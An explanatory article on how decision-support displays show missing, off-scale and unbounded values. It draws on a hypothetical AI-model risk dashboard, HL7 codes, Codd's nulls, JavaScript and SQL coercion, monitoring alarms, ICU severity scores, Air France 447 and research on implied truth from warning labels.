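# How to display unknown and unbounded values in decision-support interfaces, and how operators come to overtrust them

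## What can an empty field or a symbol in place of a number mean?

A decision-support interface is a display that gives a person figures, warnings or verdicts to act on. Examples include control room panels, cockpit instruments, the laboratory page of a patient's record, and the dashboard a company uses to compare AI models before deploying one. Such displays usually have a cell for every quantity, and eventually some cell has no number to show. Designers then use a dash, a blank, a zero, "N/A" or an infinity sign. Each of these can stand for several quite different situations, and the person reading the display (the operator) often cannot tell which one applies. One danger is overtrust, which means trusting a system to do more than it can.

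In a hypothetical case, a company compares six AI models for its accounts department, where most of them would pay invoices without human involvement. One column of the dashboard is headed "Risk: expected loss per 1,000 payments, US$", and all six of its cells show a dash.

| Model | Why the cell has no number | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody has run the test. | Run it. |
| B | The test software crashed after 400 of 1,000 trial payments. | Repair the fault and repeat the test. |
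| C | The model will only sort invoices and has no way to pay anyone. | Nothing, unless someone gives it access to payments. |
| D | The vendor ran the test and keeps the result confidential. | Ask for access, or have someone with clearance read the result. |
| E | The loss went past $10,000, the most that the test can record. | Treat the model as high-risk now. Look for a wider test only if the exact size would change the decision. |
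| F | A program tried to prove a ceiling on the loss and found none. | Limit the damage by other means, such as a small bank balance, or try a different analysis. |

An operator who takes all six dashes to mean "no data yet" will wait for a result on A that nobody is working on. They will also treat E, whose losses the company has seen, the same as C, which cannot lose money by paying. Short labels can also mislead. Many readers would take "Test failed" in B's cell to mean that the model had failed the test, when the test itself had broken.

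A placeholder is whatever a display shows in place of a value. The number that would normally appear there can be a model output, which is whatever a model returns for a given input, such as a text, an action or an estimate. It can also come from a verifier, which is a program, model or person that checks an output or a system against a stated requirement, for instance that no payment exceeds $500. A verifier's result can also be inconclusive, showing neither that the requirement holds nor that it fails.

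Coverage is the share of items that somebody checked or measured. Here, D and E were both tested, so two of the six models have been measured, and B's interrupted test reached 40% of its trial payments. A reader who counted dashes would put coverage at zero. Coverage can also be incomplete where no dash appears. *Toward Systematic Considerations of Missingness in Visual Analytics* (2021) separates a missing value from a missing entity (a whole row) and a missing attribute (a whole column). It also grades gaps by whether people see them directly, infer them with effort, or never think of them. Readers see a dash directly, but a seventh model that nobody entered in the table has no row, and few readers will notice that it is missing.

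False reassurance occurs when a display leads an operator to believe things are safe without showing that they are. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means relying on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. When a cell is empty, both can lead to an omission error, in which a person fails to act on a problem because the automation did not report it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists overlooked problems of this kind among the effects of automation bias. Complacency and automation bias overlap, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) attributes both largely to how people divide their attention.

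### Missing, unspecified, off-scale and unbounded values

A missing value is one that exists, or could exist, but is not available to the display. Models A, B and D all have missing values, even though D's figure is in the vendor's files and A's will not exist until someone runs the test.

An off-scale value is a real value outside the range that the instrument or test can report. Model E's loss is off-scale. The company doesn't know the exact figure, but it knows the loss is above $10,000, which the dash doesn't show.

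An unbounded value is a quantity with no finite limit, either because the person in charge set none or because nobody can prove one. Model F's loss is unbounded for the second reason. Its true loss may be tiny, but the attempted proof found no upper limit. A weak method or cautious assumptions can lead to that result as easily as a dangerous model can.

An unspecified value is a setting that nobody has chosen. None of the six dashes stands for one, but the next column might well contain some if it gave the largest loss the company will accept from each model. Somebody has to choose each of those limits, because no test can determine them, and until then there is nothing to compare the risk figures with. An unspecified limit still needs a decision, whereas an unbounded one means the company has decided not to set a cap. Software that stores both as an empty field loses this difference.

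No value exists for C, because it cannot pay. A $0 in its cell would look like a test result, although one could argue for it on the grounds that a model that cannot pay cannot lose money by paying. The zero would rank C as the safest payer of the six, and it would probably still be there after somebody had given C access to the bank account. In A's cell, a zero would be plainly wrong. *Toward Systematic Considerations of Missingness in Visual Analytics* calls this "disguised missing", where a value is present but is a default, like the 1 May that a user leaves in the birthday field for privacy.

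### Estimates, upper bounds and lower bounds

Even if the cells held numbers, the heading wouldn't show whether each one was an estimate, an upper bound or a lower bound. Nobody knows the true expected loss, *L*, exactly. An estimate is a best guess at *L*, which may be higher or lower than the guess. An upper bound *U* comes with the claim that *L* ≤ *U*, so it limits how large the expected loss can be. A lower bound *K* comes with the claim that *K* ≤ *L*, so it limits how small the expected loss can be.

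This distinction determines what a figure can prove. Suppose the company accepts a loss of at most $2,000. A model demonstrably meets that limit if its upper bound is $2,000 or less, and demonstrably breaks it if its lower bound is above $2,000. Otherwise, the question is open. For example, an estimate of $1,200 looks like a pass on its own, but with an upper bound of $5,000 it doesn't settle the question. Model E breaks the limit because its lower bound is $10,000. Model F has no upper bound, and its lower bound is only the $0 that applies to any loss, so the question remains open and F could even be the safest payer on the list.

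Some upper bounds are proved, while others come from sampling and hold only with a stated confidence. If 1,000 independent trial payments contain no mistakes, the natural estimate of the error rate is 0, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 0.3%. This is because a system with error rate *p* makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials with probability (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The same test can therefore appear in a cell as "0%" or "below 0.3%". A bound such as "the probability is at most 1" is correct but vacuous, because it excludes nothing.

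### The two meanings of the infinity sign

The meaning of ∞ depends on where it appears, even though the sign looks more informative than a dash. On a budget indicator, which tracks the use of money, fuel or permitted risk against an allowance, "limit: ∞" means that no cap was set, so the operator may use more. On a risk bound, "loss ≤ ∞" means that the analysis has not ruled out any loss, however large, which is usually a reason to hold back.

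"Spending ≤ ∞" and "loss ≤ ∞" are both true whatever happens, so an alarm set to sound when either becomes false will never sound. The infinity on the budget means that someone decided not to limit spending, and that person can reverse the decision at any time. The infinity on the risk bound means that someone tried to find a limit on the loss and failed, and replacing it with a finite limit takes a better analysis or a different system. An operator who has learned from the budget panel that ∞ means "no restriction" could easily misread the risk panel beside it the same way.

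Many programs also return infinity (∞) when a result is too large for the number format or when they divide by zero. The symbol then indicates a fault in the calculation and gives no information about the budget or the risk.

### The absence codes of HL7

Health Level Seven International (HL7), which sets standards for exchanging health records, publishes two lists of codes for the reasons a value may be absent. HL7's *DataAbsentReason*, the list for its newer exchange standard, FHIR, has 15 codes, including "not-performed" for a test that did not take place and "masked" for information withheld for security or privacy. Under "unknown", it has separate codes for "not-asked", "asked-declined" and "temp-unknown", which means the value may still arrive. The older list, NullFlavor, has 16 active codes in a hierarchy, according to HL7's *CodeSystem* entry. FHIR still allows NullFlavor as an optional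 extension, but HL7's *Extension* page calls for "considerable care" in its use.

The six dashes fit the two lists as follows.

| Model | FHIR code | NullFlavor code |
|---|---|---|
| A, no test run | not-performed | NASK (not asked) |
| B, test crashed | error | none specific; NAVU (not available) comes closest |
| C, not applicable | not-applicable | NA |
| D, result withheld | masked | MSK |
| E, above the range | positive-infinity, loosely | OTH (other), loosely |
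| F, no finite bound found | none | none |

The first four are clearly better than a dash, but E is harder. HL7 defines "positive-infinity" as a value too high to represent "due to a floating point processing error", and E's test stopped counting at $10,000 without any such error. NullFlavor has a code, TRC or "trace", for an amount greater than zero but too small to quantify, but none for an amount too large to quantify, which matters more on a risk display. FHIR can store E as 10,000 with a "greater than" sign, using its number format rather than an absence code.

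Neither list covers F, because the lists describe why a value is absent, and F's difficulty is what anyone can prove about a value. NullFlavor does have a code for positive infinity, PINF, which would be correct in a field for the upper bound. In a field for the loss itself, it would mean that the loss is infinite, which nobody has shown. Neither list has a code for a limit that nobody has chosen, or a way to record that B's test got through 400 payments before it stopped.

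How much the codes convey also depends on how people use them. The default in NullFlavor is NI, "no information", which gives no reason, so a sender who takes the default tells the reader no more than a dash would. A local system may adopt only part of a list. The Danish value set *ehealth-data-absent-reason*, in a draft build of version 3.3.0, contains just "asked-declined" and "error", which leaves no way to say that nobody ran a test. Even an accurate code can do harm. "Masked" reveals that a result exists, and HL7 warns that this may itself breach confidentiality. A code in a record helps the operator only once a designer has turned it into words. Where a code has no display text, HL7 tells implementers to map the concept into their application and not simply print the code.

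### Codd's two kinds of missing value

The same problem arises in how databases store missing values. E. F. Codd, who created the relational model on which most business databases rest, wrote about it in SIGMOD Record (1986) and at length in his 1990 book *The Relational Model for Database Management, Version 2*. He called a value missing but applicable if it exists and somebody could enter it later, such as the price a supplier charges for a part it is known to stock. He called a value missing and inapplicable if the property does not apply to the object, such as the name of an unmarried employee's spouse. In his scheme, the database stores an "A-mark" for an applicable value and an "I-mark" for an inapplicable one, and he suggested displaying them as "??" and "!!".

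He insisted that a mark is not a value, and he rejected a proposal from critics of his earlier work that administrators pick an ordinary value in each column to mean "missing". Under his rules, a known number plus an A-mark gives an A-mark, so a total that includes an unknown loss is unknown. Similarly, if an employee has no recorded birth date, the test of whether they were born after 1 January 1966 returns "maybe" instead of true or false. Any user with permission to update a column can replace an A-mark with a number, but changing a value to an I-mark, or an I-mark to a value, takes special authorization. That precaution would suit a risk dashboard, where people stop considering a question once it is marked "not applicable", though somebody may later need to revisit it.

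The scheme does little to distinguish the six dashes, though. C gets an I-mark, and the other five models all get A-marks because each has an expected loss that the database does not hold. An A-mark doesn't record why the value is missing, whether anyone is working on it, or what people already know about it, so it again omits the fact that E's loss is known to exceed $10,000. The scheme also handles addition awkwardly. A number plus an I-mark gives an I-mark, so adding C's entry to another model's loss yields "inapplicable", when the sensible answer is the other model's loss.

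Codd conceded that there were many other ways to classify missing information, and that this part of his theory was less well founded than the rest. Yue (1991), in *A More General Model For Handling Missing Information In Relational DataBases*, argued that a general database model needs three interpretations of an empty field. The third interpretation database theorists usually add is that nobody knows whether a value exists. This would suit a model whose future access to payments is still undecided. By Yue's account, distinguishing three interpretations leads to a logic with seven truth values unless one simplifies it, and Yue proposed a simplification that uses only three truth values.

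In practice, SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases, has a single null for all missing data, as Kuznetsov (2023) points out in *Typed unknown values*. A dashboard that reads its risk column from an SQL database may therefore receive the same null for all six models, and its designer can recover why each value is missing only if somebody stored the reasons in a separate column.

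## How does software turn an unknown value into a reassuring one?

A risk figure usually passes through several programs before it reaches a screen. One computes it, another writes it into a message, a third compares it with a limit, and a fourth may add it to a total. Each program has its own rule for values that are not ordinary numbers, so a missing or unbounded value can appear on the screen as a green zero even though every program has followed its documentation and none has reported an error.

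### From Infinity to a green 0.00

Model F from the invoice example shows how this can happen. The attempted proof gave no upper bound on F's loss. Suppose the dashboard displays an upper bound on each model's expected loss per payment, in dollars, and turns the cell green if the bound is less than 0.05. The analysis runs in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and returns Infinity for F. JavaScript counts Infinity as a number, according to web.dev, Google's site for web developers. The display is still correct at this point, because "Infinity < 0.05" is false and the cell would not turn green.

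The server then sends the bound to the browser as JSON, a text format for exchanging data. The format's standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), does not permit Infinity as a number. JavaScript's built-in function for writing JSON writes null instead, although it stops with an error for some other values it cannot write. *JSON.stringify()*, a page of Mozilla's MDN web documentation, gives the example of a list containing NaN (an error value meaning "not a number"), null and Infinity, which becomes a list of three nulls.

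The browser now compares null with 0.05. Under TC39's *Abstract Operations*, the chapter of the JavaScript standard that covers conversions, null becomes 0 wherever an operation needs a number. The "less than" comparison applies this conversion automatically, so "null < 0.05" is true and the cell turns green.

The page rounds the figure to two decimal places before printing it. If the programmer applies the rounding function directly to null, JavaScript stops with an error. This is the only point in the chain where somebody would probably notice the fault. Converting the value to a number first, the obvious repair, hides the fault again because null becomes 0 and the cell shows "0.00". Checking the raw data for zeros would not catch it either, because under the standard "null == 0" is false even though "null < 0.05" is true.

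This example is constructed from the documentation, not taken from a recorded incident, and a single check for null would prevent the error. But the way a programmer arranges the data can also produce the same zero and make an untested model look safe. Nobody ran the test on Model A, and JavaScript would typically represent the missing result as "undefined", which converts to NaN, not 0. If the server stores each result in a named field, the JSON function drops A's field, the browser reads "undefined", and the cell does not turn green. If the server stores the results in a list, the function writes null in A's place to keep the other entries in position. The browser converts that null to 0, and the cell turns green.

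A blank text field also converts to 0, whereas the text "N/A" converts to NaN, so empty spreadsheet cells are more dangerous than cells where somebody typed a reason for the missing value. Programmers often write "risk || 0" to keep the word NaN off a page, but this replaces NaN, null and undefined alike with 0. Another shorthand, "risk | 0", cuts off decimals by converting the number to a 32-bit integer, which also turns NaN and Infinity into 0, even when no JSON is involved.

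Sending the special values as text avoids the problem. The OPC Foundation's *Floating-point*, part of a standard for industrial automation, requires programs to send them in JSON as the strings "Infinity", "-Infinity" and "NaN". JavaScript converts the text "Infinity" back to the number Infinity, so F's cell would correctly fail the test for green. However, every program that reads the field must expect text where it normally finds a number.

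### NaN and the wording of a rule

NaN arises when a calculation has no meaningful numerical result. If a test crashes before the first trial payment, the model has made 0 mistakes in 0 trials, so its error rate is 0 / 0, which is NaN. MDN's *NaN* explains that any comparison of NaN with a number by >, <, >= or <= is false. This behaviour comes from IEEE 754, the standard for computer arithmetic with fractions, so it is not limited to JavaScript.

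For ordinary numbers, "alarm if the risk exceeds the limit" and "allow only if the risk is within the limit" express the same policy. They differ when the risk is NaN. Both "NaN > 0.05" and "NaN <= 0.05" are false, so the alarm stays silent but the permission rule blocks the action. The table gives the results in JavaScript for a limit of 0.05.

| Value that reaches the rule | Alarm if risk > 0.05 | Allow only if risk ≤ 0.05 |
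|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Silent | Allows |
| 0.30 | Sounds | Blocks |
| Infinity | Sounds | Blocks |
| NaN or undefined | Silent | Blocks |
| null or blank text | Silent | Allows |

A programmer can switch between the two policies by accident. The rule "If the risk exceeds the limit, block the payment, otherwise allow it" gives the same answer as the permission rule for every ordinary number, but it allows the payment when the risk is NaN. Tests that use only ordinary numbers will not reveal the difference.

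A rule should therefore permit something only on evidence, rather than by default. This is not quite enough, because a null still passes as a zero, as the last row of the table shows. The rule must first check that the value is a finite number, then compare it with the limit. JavaScript's Number.isFinite makes this check without converting the value, so it rejects null, blank text, NaN and Infinity. The older isNaN function is a poor substitute because it converts its input first and so treats null as the number 0. An alarm can follow the same principle by sounding unless the risk is a finite number within the limit.

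Such a rule stops payments whenever the measurement fails, even when the model is safe. If that happens every week, somebody will want to switch the rule off. For a payment system, a delay is usually cheaper than an unlimited loss, but some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have no safe way to stop.

### Averages and totals that leave out the gaps

NaN tends to carry through a calculation. Adding it to a number gives NaN, so programmers can usually catch an error by testing once at the end, according to MDN. But when databases and statistical software summarise a column, they often skip missing entries.

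SQL's average of 0.02, 0.04 and NULL is 0.03, because the database adds the two known values and divides by two. If these are the error rates of three models, the third could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the true average is between 0.02 and about 0.35. The figure of 0.03 is a fair estimate only if the unmeasured model resembles the measured ones, which is doubtful if, for example, its test crashed because it behaved strangely. SQL's maximum also skips nulls, so a tile labelled "worst error rate" would show 0.04 even if the third model's rate were higher.

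SQL only partly follows Codd's rule that a known number plus a missing one is missing. Adding 0.02 and NULL within a row gives NULL, but summing the same two entries down a column gives 0.02. Whether a total reveals the gap therefore depends on how the table is laid out. A query can return both the number of rows and the number of non-null entries, so an interface could show the operator the coverage with little extra work, for example as "0.03, from 2 of 3 models".

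Filters have a similar weakness. In SQL, a comparison with NULL gives "unknown", and a query keeps only the rows for which its condition is true. Untested models therefore appear neither in a list of models with a risk above 0.05 nor in a list of models with a risk of 0.05 or less. By contrast, a check constraint, which the database enforces when somebody enters data, rejects an entry only if its condition is false. A column that requires a risk of at most 0.05 will therefore accept a null unless the designer forbids nulls separately.

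In pandas, a Python library that many data analysts use, the sum of a column whose entries are all missing is 0 by default. If a fault stops an incident log from recording anything in March, a dashboard can then show "Incidents in March: 0". Pandas follows the mathematical convention that the sum of no numbers is 0, which ensures that group totals add up to the overall total even if one group is empty. The convention suits an empty group better than one whose values exist but are missing. An analyst can make pandas return a missing sum unless the column has at least one real value. The average of an all-missing column is missing by default, so two dashboard tiles computed from the same column can differ, with one showing a blank and the other a zero.

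### What monitoring tools do when data stop arriving

Server monitoring tools constantly have to handle missing data, because machines restart and networks drop messages. Amazon CloudWatch, which monitors systems on Amazon's cloud, and Grafana, a widely used tool for dashboards and alerts, let the operator choose among the same four policies for missing data, though they name them differently.

| Policy for a gap | CloudWatch | Grafana | Cost |
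|---|---|---|---|
| Treat it as healthy | notBreaching | Normal | A dead machine looks the same as a quiet one. |
| Treat it as a breach | breaching | Alerting | Network faults and planned shutdowns raise false alarms. |
| Keep the last state | ignore | Keep Last State | A machine that died while healthy stays green, and an old alarm can outlast its cause. |
| Report "no data" | missing (default) | No Data (default) | Somebody has to notice a third state and find out what caused it. |

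How an alarm should treat missing data depends on why the data might be missing. Some measurements, such as a count of rejected payments, appear only when something goes wrong. An hour without any is usually good news, and treating the gap as a breach would set off the alarm every quiet night. Other measurements, such as a server's processor load, should arrive every minute. A gap in these suggests a fault, so treating it as healthy defeats the purpose of the alarm.

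Keeping the last state avoids a burst of messages each time a connection drops for a minute. After a day without data, however, the colour on the screen still shows yesterday's state, and the operator can tell only if the panel also shows when the last measurement arrived.

Reporting "no data" is the most accurate of the four options and a sensible default, though it leaves a person to work out what the missing data means. In CloudWatch, an alarm that lacks data enters the INSUFFICIENT_DATA state, but nobody is notified unless someone has set up an action for that state. Many teams set up notifications only for the alarm state, so in practice "no data" gets little more attention than "healthy".

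Where the source allows it, a better remedy is to have the machine send an explicit 0 every minute when nothing has gone wrong. A zero then means that the machine is working and has nothing to report, so a gap must have another cause. None of these settings helps if an earlier program has replaced a null with 0, because the monitoring tool then receives an ordinary measurement instead of a gap.

### Unmeasured organs that count as healthy

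Intensive care has long had a similar convention for severity scores. When a measurement is missing, researchers and hospital databases commonly score it as normal, which adds nothing to the patient's total. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) rates six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe failure) and adds the ratings to give a total between 0 and 24. APACHE II gives points for the abnormality of 12 physiological measurements, plus points for age and chronic illness.

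Counting a missing rating as 0 can lower a SOFA score but never raise it, because 0 is the lowest rating. A SOFA total from an incomplete record is therefore a lower bound. If a patient's ratings for four organ systems total 5 and nobody has measured the other two, the complete score lies between 5 and 13, since each missing rating could be as high as 4. A screen that shows "SOFA 5" presents the lowest possible score as the measured one.

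Scoring a missing value as normal can also make a patient appear to recover. Suppose a patient's bilirubin, a blood measurement that SOFA uses to score the liver, is high enough on Monday for 3 points, and the laboratory does not measure it on Tuesday. The software then lowers the total by 3, even if the patient is no better. Carrying Monday's result forward avoids this drop, but it would also hide a real change.

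Replacing unknown values with reassuring ones also distorts comparisons between hospitals, because it makes patients look healthier and so lowers the number of deaths their severity scores predict. Analysts often divide the actual number of deaths in a unit by this prediction. If a unit has 20 deaths and complete records would predict 20, the ratio is 1. If gaps in the records lower the prediction to 16, the ratio rises to 1.25, and the unit appears to have 25% more deaths than expected. The unit could improve its ratio by ordering more tests, even if the tests changed nothing about the care.

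Scoring missing values as normal has a reasonable defence. Doctors order tests partly because they suspect a problem, so a patient with no bilirubin measurement is more likely to have a healthy liver than a patient with one. Excluding every patient with a missing value would distort the results more, because patients with complete records tend to be the sickest. The convention is also simple enough to use at the bedside, and hospitals can apply it consistently. If statisticians fitted the prediction formula to records that followed the same convention, the formula already allows for some of the convention's effect.

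This defence depends on a doctor having looked at the patient and decided the test was unnecessary. It is much weaker when the gap has another cause. A patient may die or move to another ward before anyone takes blood. A sedated patient cannot show how alert they would otherwise be, and under the convention they may score as fully conscious. Software that recalculates the score every hour from electronic records will find many gaps simply because the next test is not yet due. The convention is therefore more defensible for research on large groups than for a live display about one patient, where "5, with two organ systems unmeasured" takes little more space than "5".

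### The stall warning on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident authority, reconstructed the sequence of events from the flight recorders and found that part of the aircraft's warning system had gone silent because a measurement was invalid (*Final Report*, 2012).

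Shortly after 2:10 UTC, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes an aircraft uses to measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60 within moments, and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the copilot continued to pull it up.

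The warning stopped after 54 seconds, although the stall had become far worse. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet and falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. Its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was above 40 degrees, up from about 6 degrees when the continuous warning began.

The stall warning went silent because of a rule in the aircraft's design. The warning depends on small sensors that measure the angle of attack, and these need enough airflow to work reliably. If the airspeed measurements of all three air-data units fall below 60 knots, the system marks the angle of attack as invalid and the stall warning cannot operate. According to BEA, the rule was mainly meant to prevent spurious warnings. This is sensible, since an aircraft taxiing to the runway is also below 60 knots and does not need a stall warning. However, the rule did not distinguish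 an aircraft moving slowly on the ground from one falling through the air with very low speed readings.

The rule also reversed the feedback the crew received. Soon after 2:12:15, the copilot correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid again, and the warning came back. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall. The cockpit had no direct display of the angle of attack to correct this impression.

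Of the four monitoring policies, the stall warning followed the one that treats a gap as healthy. Treating the gap as a breach would have produced false warnings on the ground. Keeping the last state would have left the warning on after the 54 seconds, which would have been correct on this flight but might have prolonged a false warning on another. A separate message that the stall warning was unavailable would have been accurate, but the crew already had many messages to deal with. After the accident, the investigators recommended reviewing how the stall warning works at very low speeds, according to the aviation magazine Flying.

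The silence did not cause the stall, and it is hard to say how much it contributed to the outcome. The pilots had not responded correctly while the warning was sounding, and according to the aviation news site AVweb, they never mentioned it during those 54 seconds. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the investigation, the crew may have thought the warnings were false, or they may have mistaken the shaking of the aircraft for a sign of flying too fast. A continuous warning might not have changed their minds, but an intermittent one that returned when they lowered the nose could only have made the correct diagnosis harder.

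A second display, on the ground, continued to look normal. Air traffic control in Dakar, Senegal, was due to take over the flight and had created a flight plan for it in an experimental system. The system generated a "virtual" flight from the plan and moved it along the expected route, although Dakar had no radio contact or data link with the aircraft. At 3:41, almost an hour and a half after the crash, the screen still showed Air France 447 as a green square.

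The symbol was accurate for anyone who knew how to read it. According to BEA, the square meant that the system had a flight plan, and green meant that the controller had accepted responsibility for the flight. An aircraft transmitting its position appeared as a solid triangle. At 2:48, the Dakar controller told his colleague on Sal, in Cape Verde, that the flight had not yet made contact. At 4:07, the Dakar controller nevertheless confirmed again that the flight was due to leave his area at 3:45, and the controller on Sal pointed out that it was already 4:08.

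## Why do people take the absence of a warning as good news?

Even when software shows a missing value as blank, the reader may assume an answer. If a dashboard puts red flags on some models, many readers will assume that somebody checked the others and found nothing wrong. This is often a reasonable guess, but it misleads readers who overestimate how much was checked. Other readers never notice that anything is missing.

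The most direct measurements come from research on news headlines. After the 2016 US election, Facebook began tagging stories that fact-checkers had disputed. False stories are much easier to write than to check, so most of them carry no tag. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested whether tagging some false headlines makes people more inclined to believe the untagged ones.

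### The headline experiments

For Study 1, the researchers recruited 5,271 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw 24 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of them true and half invented, and rated their accuracy on a four-point scale. A control group saw no tags. In the other group, six of the twelve false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers".

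With the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines averaged 0.220 in the control group. In the group that saw tags on some false headlines, the tagged ones averaged 0.187 and the untagged ones 0.229. Untagged true headlines also averaged higher in that group, at 0.542 compared with 0.530 in the control group.

An increase of 0.009 is tiny, equivalent to one rating in 37 moving up a single step on the original scale. It is probably not due to chance, since the estimate for all untagged headlines together was 0.011, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.005 to 0.018, but it took 126,214 ratings to measure it that precisely. The effect was about a third as large as the tag's own effect, which was also small, perhaps because many participants overlooked the tag or did not understand it. When the researchers asked some participants who had seen tags about the untagged headlines,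 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified them.

Study 2 used a much more obvious label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants had all said they would be willing to share political content on social media. Each saw 32 headlines, half of them false, and said whether they would consider sharing each one. The instructions said that Snopes, a fact-checking website, had checked 75% of the headlines, and explained what a label or its absence meant. One group saw no labels, another saw "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones. The table shows how often participants would consider sharing each type of headline.

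| Type of headline | No labels | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, labelled | none in this group | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unlabelled | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unlabelled | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, labelled | none in this group | none in this group | 46.0% |

Participants said they would share unlabelled false headlines 6.4 percentage points more often when the only labels were on other false headlines. Labelling true headlines as well slightly reversed the effect. With "FALSE" labels only, 38.3% of participants thought that fact-checkers had verified the unlabelled headlines, compared with 16.0% when "TRUE" labels were also present. The sharing choices were hypothetical, and people may decline to share a story they believe because of what their friends would think.

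A small effect on each headline can matter because it applies to every false headline without a tag. In Study 1, a tag lowered the rating of a false headline by 0.033, and its absence raised the rating by 0.009. These two effects cancel out when about 21% of false headlines have tags. Using the figures from Study 2, the break-even point is about 32%, close to the one-third that Pennycook and colleagues give. Below that point, tagging would make false news more believable or more widely shared overall. The calculation assumes that the effect on untagged headlines is the same at any level of coverage, but the effect probably shrinks if people know that fact-checkers check very little.

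### How much a missing flag should reassure

Pennycook and colleagues also showed that the effect does not depend on readers being careless. Using Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence, they found that a missing warning should raise a reader's belief in a headline.

For example, suppose that half of all headlines are true and that fact-checkers check half of them, chosen without regard to whether they are true. They flag 90% of the false headlines they check and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones. A true headline then stays unflagged with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.975, and a false one with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.55. As true and false headlines are equally common, the probability that an unflagged headline is true is

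0.975 / (0.975 + 0.55) = 0.975 / 1.525 ≈ 0.64.

The missing flag should therefore somewhat reassure someone who started at 0.5. The reassurance should grow with the share of headlines, *c*, that fact-checkers check, because the probability becomes (1 − 0.05*c*) / (2 − 0.95*c*).

| Share of headlines checked | Probability that an unflagged headline is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.64 |
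| 90% | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0.90 |

The reasoning is sound at every level of coverage, so readers who go wrong have usually misjudged the coverage. Someone who thinks fact-checkers check 90% of headlines, when they check only 10%, will put the probability at 0.83 instead of 0.52. Nothing on the page would correct them, because an unflagged headline looks the same at either level of coverage.

The participants in Study 2 had good reason to trust unlabelled headlines. In the group with "FALSE" labels only, 12 of the 16 false headlines had a label. That left 16 true and four false headlines unlabelled, so 80% of the unlabelled headlines were true. If fact-checkers had checked three-quarters of the true headlines, as the instructions implied, they had verified 12 of those 20. The 38.3% of participants who thought unlabelled headlines had passed a check were therefore right about most of them. The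 explanation of the labelling policy gave participants a reason to trust unlabelled headlines, and the four false ones seemed more credible because most of the others were true. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026), however, cites the implied truth effect as one that survives such an explanation.

If checkers label every headline they check, whatever the result, an unlabeled headline has not been checked, and its probability of being true stays at 0.5. The explicit zeros in server monitoring work the same way. The 0.5 also depends on how the checkers choose headlines. If they start with the most suspicious ones, the unchecked headlines are more likely than average to be true. But if a vendor tests its model only on tasks it expects the model to do well, the model probably does worse than average on the untested tasks.

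An overall coverage figure can also mislead. According to a leaked email that Pennycook and colleagues cite, Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it. Coverage of stories less than a day old was therefore close to zero, however many Facebook eventually tagged. The company with the invoice models could have the same problem if its program reviews 95% of all payments but can't read invoices in French. The operator would then learn nothing from the absence of a flag on a French invoice.

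### Replications and labels for AI-generated content

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2019), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, looked for the same effect and did not find it. They ran their experiment in May 2017 with 2,994 participants, also on Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw nine headlines, six of them false, except for a control group that saw none. Tags reading "Disputed" or "Rated false" reduced belief in the tagged headlines but did not change belief in untagged ones.

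This result does not contradict Study 1, because an effect of 0.009 would have been easy to miss with about half as many participants and fewer headlines each. Clayton and colleagues claim only that they found no evidence of large spillover effects. The true effect of a discreet tag is probably between zero and very small. The larger effect in Study 2 came with a very prominent label and a stated coverage of 75%, far more than fact-checkers manage on social media.

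Most of the evidence that warning labels work concerns the items that carry them, so it leaves open how people judge items without one. Martel and Rand conclude in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* that labels reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), they combined 21 experiments with a total of 14,133 participants. Those experiments labelled a high proportion of the false posts, so they are weak evidence about systems that label only a few.

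Labels for AI-generated content could have a similar side effect. If the law requires a label on synthetic pictures, people may assume that an unlabelled picture is a real photograph. Recent studies of such labels have not tested this directly. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) showed a labelled text to half of a representative sample of UK adults and an unlabelled text to the other half. This design can measure how a label affects the text it is attached to, but not how it affects unlabelled texts in the same feed. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that messages were about equally persuasive with an AI label, a label naming a human expert, or no label. This gives no sign that people trust an unlabelled message more, at least as measured by whether it changes their minds about a policy.

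Mitrevska and colleagues come closer to the remedy from Study 2. They showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces marked "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or not at all, while recording their eye movements and brain activity. Labelled faces drew more and shorter glances than unlabelled ones. Incorrect labels also produced a stronger brain response of a kind that researchers associate with re-evaluation. Mitrevska and colleagues argue for labelling human-made content as well as AI content. Their sample was small, and their measurements cannot show whether an unlabelled face seems more human when others have labels.

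Without labels, people may judge where something came from by how much they like it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people tend to credit works they like to human artists, regardless of who or what made them. It is unclear whether liking a picture leads people to think a person made it or results from that belief. Either way, they form a view about its origin even when the display gives no information about it.

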